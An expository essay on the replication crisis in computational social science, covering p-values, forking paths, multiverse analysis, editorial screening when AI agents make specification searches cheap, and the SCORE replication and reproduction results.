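# Reproducibility in computational social science and what it shows about AI research assistants

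## The replication crisis and why it matters for AI research assistants

Computational social science is the study of social behaviour with large datasets, computer code, and statistical or machine-learning models. Its practitioners come from sociology, political science, economics, psychology and computer science, and they study questions such as how misinformation spreads online or whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Schoch, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Reproducibility in Computational Social Science*, define the field by its data and methods because it has no distinct subject, unlike neuroscience, which studies the brain. Some definitions are narrower. Elmer (2023), in *Computational social science is growing up*, compared three prominent ones and found that each centres on the type or size of the data. The data are mostly digital traces, such as browsing histories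 and posts, which people leave behind without being surveyed. The wider definition is more useful for discussing how to check results, because published findings depend on code whether the data come from a survey of 2,000 voters or an archive of two billion posts.

Since the early 2010s, researchers re-examining published findings in psychology and neighbouring fields have found that a large share do not hold up, a problem known as the replication crisis. Checking a result can mean working through a lot of code. In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, the political scientist Carlisle Rainey (2026) looked through several public archives and estimated that a typical project has one to six scripts and 500 to 2,500 lines. Many of those lines involve a choice about which records to drop or how to measure something, and a journal article has room to mention only some of these choices. AI agents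 can now write the code, run it and draft the conclusion, so their work raises the same question of whether anyone else can check the result.

### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

In a hypothetical study, a team collects a year of posts from 1,000 users of a social media platform, half of whom post mostly by day and half mostly after midnight. A program scores every post for anger from 0 to 100. The night posters average 3 points higher than the day posters, and the team concludes that people who post at night are angrier.

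Reproducibility means getting the published result again from the same data and analysis. To test this, a second team downloads the replication package (the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a paper), runs the code, and checks whether the output matches the published result.

A result is robust if it holds on the same data under other defensible analyses. The authors started the night at midnight, but 11 p.m. would have been just as reasonable. They kept accounts that might be automated, which another analyst would have thrown out, and they chose one of several anger-scoring programs. If the gap shrinks to half a point under most of the alternatives, the finding is not robust, even though nobody made a mistake.

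A finding is replicable if it holds when someone tests the same question on new data. In this example, a third team would gather posts from 1,000 other users and look for the same gap.

A finding can pass one of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the platform stores its timestamps in Greenwich time and the analysis code treats them as local time. For users in California, "after midnight" then begins in the late afternoon. Every rerun returns exactly 3 points, so the result reproduces, but the claim about the night is false. A team that collected new posts but reused the old code would repeat the error. Social Science Space's *A psychologist explains replication and why it’s not the same as reproducibility* (2025) makes the same point more generally, saying that incorrect and even harmful research can be reproducible.

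Researchers have used these words loosely for years. The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that has organised much of the large-scale checking, concedes in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data. It settled on the three meanings above during SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined published claims across the social and behavioural sciences. The Center's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that about half of the papers SCORE tested on new data replicated, and that the different measures of credibility were only weakly related.

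### P-values and statistical significance

Even if night posters and day posters were equally angry, two groups of 500 people would almost never have exactly the same average. The team needs to know how big a gap chance alone could produce. One way is to randomly reassign the labels "night" and "day" among the 1,000 users' scores and measure the gap between the two new groups. The team does this 10,000 times. If 200 of the shuffles give a gap of 3 points or more in either direction, the p-value is 200/10,000, or 0.02. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, most social scientists call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean the finding has a 98% chance of being true, and it does not show whether a 3-point difference in anger is large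 enough to matter.

What the procedure does offer is a limit on false alarms. For any threshold α, a valid test satisfies

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

whenever there is no real effect. With α at 0.05, at most one in twenty studies of a nonexistent effect will come out significant.

The guarantee assumes that the data did not influence the choice of test, and *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) shows how easily an analyst can violate that assumption. In its example, an analyst wants to know whether a higher minimum wage changes employment, and could study teenagers or adults. The analyst looks at both, sees a larger response among teenagers, and reports the test for teenagers. That test would have been valid if the analyst had planned to study teenagers from the start. Because the same data were used to pick the group and calculate the p-value,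 the one-in-twenty limit may no longer hold. An analyst can cause this problem without meaning any harm, just by inspecting the data and then revising the analysis. P-hacking, which means trying or choosing analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, is the worse form of the same problem.

### How the crisis came to light, 2011 to 2015

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist at Cornell, published nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. In one of them, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the picture's position only after the guess. When the pictures were erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. Most psychologists still did not believe in precognition, but they were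 bothered that Bem's methods looked much like their own. If those methods could produce evidence for precognition, they could presumably produce evidence for many other false claims. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French then repeated one of the experiments three times and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs without review because it did not publish replications.

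In 2011 Tilburg University suspended Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who had been inventing datasets for years. Investigators eventually found fabrication in more than fifty of his publications, and some of his doctoral students had written their dissertations on data he gave them ready-made. In 2012 Dirk Smeesters resigned from Erasmus University Rotterdam after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn noticed that the numbers in his published work were too regular to come from real samples. Peer reviewers had passed both men's papers, but reviewers at that time seldom saw the data behind a paper, so they had little chance of noticing.

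The first large replication project made it harder to dismiss Bem's paper and the frauds as exceptions. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, reported that it had repeated 100 published psychology studies and that little more than a third gave a significant result the second time. The project's title used the word "reproducibility", but, as Schmalz (2025) points out, the group estimated replicability. That same year, *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* made a similar complaint about computational social science. It argued that mainstream social scientists were ignoring much of the new field's work, largely because its findings neither generalised nor replicated.

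### What an AI agent does with a dataset

An AI agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and reports the results. The model only produces text, so a separate program runs the commands in that text and returns the output to the model. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until it writes a final answer. Social scientists most often mention Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

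Gunsilius and colleagues describe how a researcher usually works with an AI agent. The researcher puts some datasets on the minimum wage in a folder, starts the agent, points it to the files and types a question. The instructions may specify the statistical design and the estimand (the exact quantity to be estimated), or they may be as vague as "find me something interesting". The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report. It must also decide everything the instructions left open. If the files record employment both as a headcount and as hours worked, it must pick one. If a tenth of the employers did not answer the second survey, it must drop them or fill in the missing data.

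A researcher may have little to do while an AI assistant works. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, the political scientist Andy Hall described a study that Claude Code carried out one module at a time. It first replicated the existing results, reported that they matched exactly, and asked whether to continue. After the initial prompt, Hall did almost nothing except say yes at the end of each module.

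Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). About 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The rate was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, and 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs were regular users, and the share among tenured professors was less than half that. Among agent users, 97% had AI write code for data analysis, the part of a paper that readers are least likely to see, whereas only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

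By October 2026 the share of regular users had doubled to 40%, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Neither figure is a rate for the whole profession. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited the respondents for a study that offered free access to its models, and this probably attracted people who were already curious. On the other hand, the first survey asked only about command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents solely through a desktop app. The increase itself is hard to doubt. Even these volunteers had reservations, and 70% were more optimistic about AI helping people write publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole.

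### Why social science is a hard test

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs that a machine can check. They do this in Lean, a programming language whose software rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, and mathematicians later adopted it (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove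 the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody has to read all those lines, but a person does have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one.

An analysis of the minimum wage might run to 1,000 lines, and no software can certify it the way Lean certifies a proof. A computer can confirm that the code runs and the arithmetic is right, but not that employment would have followed the same path as in the comparison region without the wage rise, or that leaving out the employers who did not answer was harmless. Those are claims about the world, and people who know the subject well disagree about them. Matching the formal object to the intended claim comes down to a careful reading of one statement in Lean, but it is most of the work in social science. A wrong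 analysis also looks like a right one, with the same kind of table and an equally confident paragraph below it.

Researchers do not seem to make up for this with careful checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of how researchers had used AI on a programming task and judged the result. In over half of them, the researcher ran the code, but automated tests and review by another person were rare. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not associated with how they had done it. Running the code catches errors that stop it, and agents have become good at removing those without help. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) found that an agent, compared with a chatbot, eliminated almost all the failures in which a script crashed or left out results, but only about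 half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value. Galiani and colleagues could count the wrong values because they knew the right ones, which a researcher with a new question does not.

Computational social science has no proof checker, so the obvious way to check a result is to redo the work, and even that is difficult. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) cites reviews of social media research in which only about 6% of published studies made their data available. Twitter let researchers share the identification numbers of tweets but not the text. Schoch and colleagues write that those numbers became meaningless when the company ended free academic access in 2023, because nobody could use them to retrieve the tweets any more. Code can also stop working as software changes. Many of the examples in the paper that introduced quanteda, a popular package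 for analysing text, run only on releases from before April 2021.

Rainey reasonably sees the agents as part of the remedy. In one of Rainey's examples, a paper gave the variance of a prior distribution as 2, but the code passed 2 to software that reads it as a standard deviation. An AI model almost always catches this kind of mistake, which a human reader would almost never notice. But catching it only requires comparing the paper with the code. Rainey suspects that current models are much weaker at judging whether the assumptions behind a causal claim are credible, where the paper and the code can agree and both be wrong.

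## How choices made during analysis produce false findings

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test. Suppose an analyst runs k independent tests, each of an effect that does not exist. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant, so all k do so with probability 0.95 to the power k. The chance of at least one false positive, meaning a significant result where there is no effect, is

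$$1-0.95^k$$

This comes to 23% for 5 tests and 64% for 20.

An analysis can allow far more than 20 tests. The hypothetical study of night posters already involved three choices: when the night starts, whether to keep accounts that might be automated, and which anger-scoring program to use. The team could also count reposts or ignore them, take each user's mean or median score, adjust for age or not, and keep or drop people who rarely post. Seven choices with two options each give 2⁷, or 128, specifications (full sets of analytic choices that each yield one estimate). If the 128 results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9%.

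The 128 specifications are not independent, because they use mostly the same posts. Moving the start of the night by an hour reclassifies a few users and barely changes the p-value. If two specifications always gave the same answer, running both would leave the false-positive rate at 5%. Real specifications fall between identical and independent, so the 128 behave like a smaller number of independent tests, but any number above one still pushes the rate over 5%.

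### The simulations of Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used a simulation to measure how much ordinary choices raise the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 random datasets, each comparing two groups of 20 simulated people with no true difference between them. They then analysed each dataset in several ways that a researcher might choose, and counted a false positive if any of these analyses gave p < 0.05.

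| What the researcher may choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Gender: adjust for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
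| All four | 60.7% |

In the top row, the researcher can test two measures and their average. Three independent tests would produce at least one false positive 14.3% of the time. The rate here is 9.5%, about what two independent tests would give, because the two measures have a correlation of 0.5 and the average overlaps with both. All four freedoms together produce a false positive about as often as 18 independent tests would. Even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, a researcher with all four freedoms still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

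Stopping data collection as soon as a result is significant produces more false positives than most researchers assumed. Someone who starts with 10 people per group, tests after adding each further person per group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data.

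They also ran a real experiment that appeared to show something impossible, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The paper first gives a short report of the experiment, and every sentence in it was true. The full report, later in the paper, adds that the team had recruited 34 students, played a third song to some of them, checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, and asked a dozen questions, including one about the father's age. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

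As a remedy, they proposed that authors disclose every variable and condition, the rule for ending data collection, and the results with and without exclusions and adjustments. They did not think that posting the data would be enough, because readers would have to run the analyses themselves to discover that the result depended on the father's age. AI agents have weakened that argument by making such checks easy. But the paper also points out that an author who can leave a condition out of the article can leave it out of the posted data, and that objection still holds.

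### How a single test can mislead

The researcher in these simulations runs several tests and picks one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why the same problem may affect researchers who run only one test, many of whom assume it doesn't. Let y be the data and φ all the choices about cleaning and analysis. If a researcher fixes φ in advance and computes T(y; φ), the p-value has its usual meaning. A researcher who tries many versions and reports the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute one test, T(y; φ(y)), where the data influenced φ, and different data would have led to a different test.

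The analyst in the minimum-wage example did this by testing only teenagers, whose response looked larger than adults'. Suppose there is no real effect in either group and the two estimates are independent and equally precise. The larger response then always has the smaller p-value, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though the analyst ran only one test.

Gelman and Loken's most detailed example is a study by the psychologists Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. When Gelman criticised it, they replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accepted this but argued that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. An effect for red alone or for pink alone would have fitted the theory just as well. Beall and Tracy counted days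 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and said this was standard in their field. Another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If the data had favoured that comparison, Beall and Tracy could have used it and still felt they had no choice in the analysis.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise analysts for what they would have done with data they never saw. They say a p-value depends on datasets that might have occurred, so it can't be calculated without knowing how the analyst would have treated them. Nobody can find this out for a human analyst, but an AI agent can start afresh on altered data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this ability to correct for choices guided by the data.

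Gelman and Loken take their examples from small, noisy psychology studies, and say that multiplicity would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurement. This is only partly reassuring for research on millions of posts, because a large sample doesn't lower the 5% false positive rate when there is no effect. It does make real effects easier to detect, often with p-values far smaller than a search through noise would produce.

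### The share of significant findings that are true

The 61% figure is the chance that a researcher who exploits all four freedoms will find an effect where none exists. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the effects that researchers look for are real, so the simulations cannot establish that share. Even so, many later articles cited the simulations as evidence of a high rate of false findings in psychology, according to *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022).

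Imagine 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Power, the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there, is 50%, so 50 of the 100 true hypotheses give significant results. At a 5% false-positive rate, so do 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 95 significant findings, 50 are true, which is 53%. Now let analytic flexibility raise the false-positive rate to 30%, close to the simulated rate for a researcher with three of the four freedoms. The false hypotheses then yield 270 significant results, and only 50 of 320 findings, or 16%, are true. In general, with π for the proportion of hypotheses that are true, β for power and α for the false-positive rate, the share is

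$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

The formula assumes that every hypothesis is either true or false, that all tests have the same power and false-positive rate, and that true and false positives are equally likely to be published. The example also keeps power at 50% as the false-positive rate rises, which is too pessimistic because trying more analyses also makes real effects more likely to reach significance. But even if power rose to 100%, only 27% of the findings would be true.

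The 10% is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If half of all hypotheses were true, the two shares would be 91% and 62.5%. The assumed power may also be too high. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, a chapter by a political scientist, says that most statistical tests in political science are radically underpowered. With 20% power and the original 10% of true hypotheses, the shares fall to 31% and 7%. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but under all of these assumptions, a higher false-positive rate greatly reduces the share of positive findings that are true.

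### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Preregistration deals with forking paths by fixing one path before anyone sees the results. Gelman, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), says that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher instead runs all the defensible specifications and reports all the results. In the night-poster study, that means publishing 128 estimates. If nearly all of them lie between 2 and 4 points, the choices hardly matter. If they run from −1 to 4, and the large ones all come from one of the anger-scoring programs, readers know to examine the choice of program.

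A specification curve shows the estimates that different analysis choices produce. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) includes one for a study of television news and political views. The upper panel shows the estimates from lowest to highest, each with a confidence interval. Below it, a grid marks the choices behind each estimate, such as the type of regression or the number of control variables. When the marks for one option cluster at one end of the curve, that option is associated with high or low estimates.

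Counting the significant results on the curve is not a valid test alone, because results from different specifications are correlated. With no real effect, about 6 of 128 specifications would be significant on average, but a typical dataset might have none and an unlucky one 50. The night-poster team can allow for this by shuffling the labels "night" and "day" among users, as it did to get a single p-value, and rerunning all 128 specifications after each shuffle. Suppose 40 specifications are significant in the real data, and only 2% of the shuffled datasets produce 40 or more. The team then has evidence of a difference that does not depend on a preferred specification. The shuffled datasets preserve the correlation between specifications, so the team does not have to estimate it.

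All this assumes that the 128 specifications are defensible. The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that most multiverse analyses never justify the alternatives they include. They warn that an uncurated multiverse can turn into an analytic "black hole", as *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports.

One bad option in a two-way choice affects half the specifications in a multiverse. If one of the seven choices is whether to convert the timestamps to local time, 64 of the 128 specifications contain the Greenwich error. Suppose another is whether to adjust for how well each user sleeps. Adjusting changes the question from whether night posters are angrier than day posters to whether they are angrier than equally rested day posters. Only 32 specifications now answer the original question correctly, and the plot gives them no more prominence than the other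 96. A critic could therefore make a solid finding look fragile by adding poor options. An author could also hide a finding's fragility by adding trivial ones.

One response is to select the options more carefully. In 2025, Heyman and colleagues proposed a four-step procedure in which independent raters judge which options are equivalent. Balaji and colleagues also worry that a list drawn up in advance may omit choices that analysts really make, and so understate the uncertainty. Their software extracts the choices from the code and reports of finished analyses and links each one to the lines it came from. A person then decides which options are acceptable without seeing how they would affect the result.

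I think that concealment is the most valuable part, but only because the judgement is still difficult. Raters can agree on a convention that is wrong, and the two fertility studies show that a field can have more than one convention. Still, Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection is not a reason to go back to a single specification, because an indefensible choice does just as much harm in an ordinary paper, where readers have no alternatives to compare it with.

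### When searching costs almost nothing

Searching through specifications used to take time, and theories of p-hacking treat that time as a deterrent. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models researchers who can either draw fresh estimates until one is favorable or rework a single estimate. Reworking becomes less attractive the further the reported result moves from the original, partly because the search takes longer. Drawing fresh estimates also becomes less attractive as experimental sites run short and the researcher's reputation suffers. AI agents remove most of the time and effort needed to rework existing data, but they do much less to lower the cost of recruiting new participants.

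Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, asked in 2026 what this means for journal editors. Economists usually support a main result with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with different controls or samples. A page of successful checks is persuasive if the author would have had trouble producing it for a false claim. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, sets out a simplified version of the argument. A researcher examines n specifications and shows the editor k favourable ones. Let A₁ be the probability of finding at least k favourable results if the hypothesis is true, and A₀ the same probability if it is false. The editor should then believe the hypothesis with probability

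$$\frac{\pi A_1}{\pi A_1+(1-\pi)A_0}$$

Suppose an editor asks for three favourable checks, under the earlier assumptions that 10% of hypotheses are true, power is 50% and the false-positive rate is 5%. If the researcher ran only those three, the hypothesis is 99% likely to be true. If the researcher ran 20 and picked three favourable ones, the probability is 60%. With 100, it is 11%, barely above the initial 10%. The editor sees three favourable checks in each case. These figures treat the checks as independent. Checks in a real search are correlated, so running more of them would weaken the evidence more slowly.

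According to the blogger dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, Fishman and Sekeres compared a 14-minute automated reproduction with the fastest human reanalysis, which took 40 hours, a ratio of about 1 to 172. They calculated that an editor who had relied on 50 checks would now need about 7,000 to keep the share of false findings at 5%. They use that figure, which rests on a single timing, to illustrate why counting checks no longer works. They also show that demanding a lower p-value is a poor substitute for demanding more disclosure, since authors can respond by searching harder for a result that meets the threshold.

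Their alternative is to list all the reasonable specifications before running any of them. In Sekeres's version, the editor then picks some at random. If one specification is drawn and its result is favourable, the hypothesis is 53% likely to be true, however many specifications the author has already tried. Larger audits are much more reliable. If the editor draws 20 independent specifications and requires six to be favourable, 98% of true hypotheses pass, compared with about 3 in 10,000 false ones.

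Cheap computing makes such audits practical. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) suggests that a large replication project that once took years may become a graduate student's summer project, and that AI reviewers could routinely test robustness. But authors have the same tools, and the economist Luis Garicano, quoted in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), expects them to run any AI referee on their papers before submitting, so that it finds nothing new. A random audit is harder to prepare for, as long as the author cannot shape the list after seeing the results.

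Sekeres stresses that the model takes both the list and the hypothesis as given. An author with an agent could run every specification on the list for 20 hypotheses and submit the hypothesis that does best. Because every specification uses the same sample, a sample in which night posters happen to look angrier will tend to show it under most of them, and the finding will pass the audit. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* predicts more papers of this kind, with a coherent theory and compelling results that fit only their own data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) therefore calls for experiments designed to challenge a hypothesis rather than for faster analysis. The simplest way to challenge the night-poster hypothesis would be to collect posts from new users, since any further specification run on the original sample would be subject to the same chance pattern.

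## What happened when people repeated and reran published studies

Testing a finding on new data takes far more work than rerunning code, because it requires recruiting participants or finding a dataset that the original study did not use. The 2015 psychology project was the first to do this for a large sample of studies. Only about two in five of its teams said they had replicated the original effect, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychology's Largest Replication Effort Reveals Low Rates of Reproducibility*. According to Replication Index, 36% of the originally significant results were significant again. The Open Science Collaboration found in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than any characteristic of the original or replication teams. This is consistent with p-hacking, which tends to produce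 p-values just under the significance threshold.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the replications had used too few people or ignored expert advice on how to run the study. To test this, 171 researchers repeated some of the replications, as the Center for Open Science describes in *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well*. They chose ten studies whose original authors had criticised the replication design in advance, revised the designs with the help of expert reviewers, and recruited much larger samples. The changes made almost no difference to the replication results. The median correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

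### SCORE's replications

The 2015 project drew its studies from three psychology journals. SCORE, which began in 2019, sampled 3,900 papers from 62 journals across the social and behavioural sciences. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it because it wanted software that could read a published claim and score how much confidence it deserved. Judging those scores requires knowing which claims hold up, and many of the programme's researchers worked on finding that out.

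Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report on attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. All the claims were positive findings, usually with p below 0.05. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not used. The teams obtained the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began.

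A replication counted as a success if it gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated the rate with each paper weighted equally, counting a paper with one success in four claims as a quarter of a success. That rate was 49.3%. In about one paper in ten, the replication was significant in the opposite direction. Rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

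Effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one variable accounts for in the other, so a typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

Statistical significance is only one way to judge whether a study replicated. Tyner and colleagues used thirteen, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. The table shows how the measures can disagree so much by applying five of them to a hypothetical pair of studies with SCORE's median values. The original found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and the replication found 0.10 among 545.

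| Measure of success | Hypothetical pair | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | No (0.02 to 0.18) | 28.6% |
| The replication effect lies inside the original's 95% confidence interval | No (0.12 to 0.37) | 38.6% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Yes (p = 0.02) | 49.3% |
| The replication effect lies inside the range expected after allowing for chance in both studies | Yes, barely (0.09 or more) | 51.2% |
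| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Yes (p < 0.001) | 74.8% |

The top row shows that the original studies got the size of the effect wrong. The bottom row tests whether there is any effect at all, but it is too lenient because it counts the original study as evidence, even though the journal may have published that study only because its result was significant. The middle row is the most useful of the five for judging whether an independent team would find the same thing, and it gives a rate of about half.

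### What a failed replication means

A failed replication does not by itself show that the original claim was false, partly because a study can miss a real effect by chance. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, but the chance is lower if the true effect is smaller. If the true correlation is 0.10, for example, a study of 545 people has only about a 65% chance of a significant result.

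The original estimates were probably too large. In a study of 206 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant result from a study that size overstates it by more than a third. Tyner and colleagues examined all the main results in a subsample of 200 papers and found that 89.6% were significant, so readers see few of the studies that would have balanced the overestimates.

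A replication can also differ from the original in a way that affects the result. Tyner and colleagues give the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. Each choice is a guess about which feature of Obama produced the effect. A wrong guess could make a sound finding fail to replicate, and so could a mistake by the team.

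These arguments can excuse too much if a defender of the original finding raises them only after a replication has failed. For the ten studies that the 171 researchers repeated, the critics had named the supposed faults beforehand, and fixing them did not bring the effects back.

van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how often the measures of success would reach the right verdict with samples like SCORE's. When the true effect was small or zero, most of them were unreliable. One test, of whether the two effects are nearly equal, worked well, but only with more than about 2,000 people in both studies. Van Aert and colleagues therefore gave up on verdicts and combined each original with its replication, correcting for the fact that nearly all the originals were significant. Their best method found evidence of an effect in 72.9% of 225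 pairs, whereas 58.7% of the replications were significant alone. In more than a fifth of the pairs, another of their methods could not tell whether the effect was absent, small, medium or large. SCORE's rate of about a half is thus better evidence about the literature as a whole than its individual verdicts are about particular papers.

### How well people and machines predicted the results

DARPA originally wanted to know whether anyone could predict which claims would hold up. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (2026), by Mody and 33 co-authors, reports the human forecasts. Two groups, Replication Markets and repliCATS, assessed 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts linked to whether each claim would replicate, and the organisers treated the price as a probability. In repliCATS, small groups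 discussed a claim and gave estimates, which were combined using a formula.

The organisers could check these forecasts against only 37 replications. Each project had several formulas for turning trades or estimates into a forecast, and the median accuracy across formulas was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, the results for the best formula in each project. Picking the best performer after seeing the outcomes is the same kind of selection that inflates p-values, so the medians are fairer. With so few claims, even the medians are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. People did better than a coin toss, which agrees with earlier work. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, also found that markets had some predictive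 power, but concluded that running the replication tells you much more.

AI systems did worse than the experts. Rajtmajer and 39 co-authors built three systems, one of which used software traders in a prediction market. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) reports that the systems learned to imitate the experts' judgements to some extent but could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. A system can learn which claims experts find plausible without learning what makes the experts right.

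These designs date from a programme that started in 2019, so they provide little evidence about current language models. The Center for Open Science has since run a contest that allows language models and agents. In the first round, ten teams trained on hundreds of earlier replications, then scored 132 claims on how likely each was to replicate (Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results Round 2 Opportunity*). The third round had 41 claims about health behaviour, and their replication rate was about 10 percentage points lower than in the earlier rounds, which the teams had already seen. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that this may have made the forecasts too optimistic. A program can learn how often claims replicate in general without learning to judge a particular claim.

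### Rerunning the original analysis

Running the same analysis on the same data ought to be much easier than a replication, since sampling error plays no part. The main obstacle is getting the data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, took 600 of SCORE's papers, searched for the data and code, and emailed the authors when the search failed. They obtained data for 146 papers (24%) and neither data nor code for 430. Political scientists shared data for 54% of their papers, economists for 39% and education researchers for 3%.

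Miske and colleagues called a result precisely reproduced if every number matched. They called it approximately reproduced if the numbers were within 15% of the originals and any p-value was within 0.05. Of the 143 papers in the final analysis, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science. The rates depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

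| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Neither, but public sources from which to rebuild the data | 11% | 38% |

The middle row uses figures from the accepted manuscript, which differ slightly from the published ones. For a paper in the bottom row, an analyst might have had to download census files, then merge and clean them as the article described. Only one paper in nine gave exactly the same numbers. This suggests that the written descriptions were often inadequate, though some analysts may have made mistakes or given up too soon. Authors who post their code may also be more careful, so the table cannot show how much the code itself helped.

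The overall rate is 74% or about 17%, depending on the denominator. The lower figure counts all 600 papers, including those without available data, so it measures the share of published results that an outsider can confirm. The higher figure is closer to an estimate of how accurately authors report their results, if papers with missing data are no worse than the rest, which nobody can check without that data.

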